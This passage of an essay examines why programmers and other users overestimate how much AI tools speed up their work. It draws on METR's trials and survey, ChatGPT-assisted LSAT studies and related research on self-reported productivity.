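In one sense the programmers' estimates were the opposite of self-serving, because a programmer who says AI made her faster credits a tool instead of herself. She would flatter herself more by saying she would have been just as fast alone.

The error could also have protected her in a less direct way. She was free to ignore the AI, so if it slowed her down, she had repeatedly made a bad choice. She might also be proud of using a new tool well. The programmers didn't think they had been slowed down, so Becker and colleagues didn't ask them to explain a slowdown, and we can't tell whether they would have blamed themselves or the AI.

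The outside experts' forecasts are the best evidence against a self-serving explanation. They had a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate prediction. They had no reason to flatter the programmers, yet they predicted a larger speedup than the programmers did. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at AI companies and may have wanted AI to do well, but the economists were mostly academics and gave almost the same figure. A general belief in the technology is therefore enough to explain the programmers' forecasts. It doesn't fully explain the programmers' estimates after the study, because by then they had spent weeks doing the work and the experts had not.

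The programmers may have kept their belief because AI made the work feel easier. One said that using it "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued using Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it other than speed.

If programmers tend to forget time that takes little effort, they could underestimate how long they worked, but they would have to forget a lot to explain their estimates. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, programmers with AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% checking and cleaning up its output. Someone who took 119 minutes and forgot all the waiting, checking and cleaning up would still remember about 104 minutes, well above the 80 that the programmers' estimates imply.

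Optimism about AI also affects people who aren't programmers. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI on 20% of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but used it on 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved participants time or effort. In other experiments, people overestimated the benefit of an AI system even when it was a sham.

Nobody varied self-focus in the METR trial. The programmers usually recorded their screens, but they did so both with and without AI, so the recordings can't explain the difference. The Duvals' theory doesn't clearly apply, because it concerns how people explain failures they know about.

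The researchers could have asked each programmer how much AI had sped up the other fifteen, which would have helped to separate overrating the tool from overrating oneself. If the answers had also averaged about 20%, the programmers were probably just too optimistic about AI. If they had thought the others gained much less, they were overrating themselves.

### Reasoning problems solved with ChatGPT

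Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, came closer to asking such a question. Their participants were American online workers, not experts. In the first study, 246 of them attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message about each problem. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50.

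Participants also guessed how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone and how many they would have solved without it. Fernandes and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the problems 100 times and took the figure for people without AI from an earlier study of 3,543 people.

| | Participants' average guess | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.74 | 13.65 |
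| Person without AI | 11.61 | 9.45 |

Participants overrated ChatGPT by about four problems and, if they were typical of people without AI, themselves by about two. The guesses about ChatGPT vary so widely that some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, which inflates the average guess. But the researchers divided participants into four groups by score, and two of those groups showed no sign of such entries. Their guesses about ChatGPT averaged 17.7 and 18.0.

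The participants thought that ChatGPT would have done better without them, and they were right. If they had wanted to look clever, they could have claimed that they had improved on its answers. They also thought that it had raised their score by 4.9 problems, while the comparison with the earlier study suggests 3.5. Like the programmers, they overestimated how much AI had helped, though in their case it did help.

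The second study doesn't support the conclusion, easily drawn from the first, that AI makes people overconfident. In it, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and the researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Problems solved | Self-estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

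ChatGPT raised people's scores and their self-estimates by about the same amount, and people with and without it overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. It made little difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without ChatGPT and only 5 from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly.

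In the two studies behind Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who said they understood AI technically overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. One of the researchers says in the release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but this is a stronger claim than the data support. The correlations account for about 4% of the differences between people, and the researchers did not test whether teaching people about AI would make them more overconfident.

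### Estimates since the tools improved

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. The results suggest that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

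METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred them. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI would save a programmer 5% of her time on eight of ten equally long tasks and 80% on the other two, her true saving is 20%. But if she holds back those two, the experiment will measure a saving of only 5%.

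This also makes self-estimates harder to check. If she correctly says that AI saves her 20%, she will seem to be exaggerating fourfold. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered to do. A researcher who makes a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the chart is worth only an hour of her time, she has gained nothing.

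Respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in the first trial believed at about that time, which was that AI cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but their agreement with the programmers isn't evidence that they were, because the programmers were wrong.

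METR itself warns that the answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality" and cites the error of about 40 percentage points in its own trial. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

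METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively thinks the most likely explanation is that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, they did better than Pronin's students, most of whom stood by their self-ratings after reading about the bias. But the staff may instead have lowered their estimates too far, or AI may help less with the work they do.

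Research on current tools still relies heavily on self-reports. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that favourable results are more common when researchers ask programmers about their productivity than when they measure it.

Programmers may also overlook extra work that falls to their colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined work records from 718 companies and found that AI made programmers more productive at coding. But after companies adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer can therefore be right about her own speed and still overestimate how much AI has helped her team.

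METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same job, making a program run faster, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Participants had eight hours and used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. Everyone had AI, so the experiment can't show how much time AI saves compared with working without it. If METR could recruit a third group willing to work without AI, it could ask the other two how much time they thought AI had saved them and measure how accurate those estimates are with current tools.
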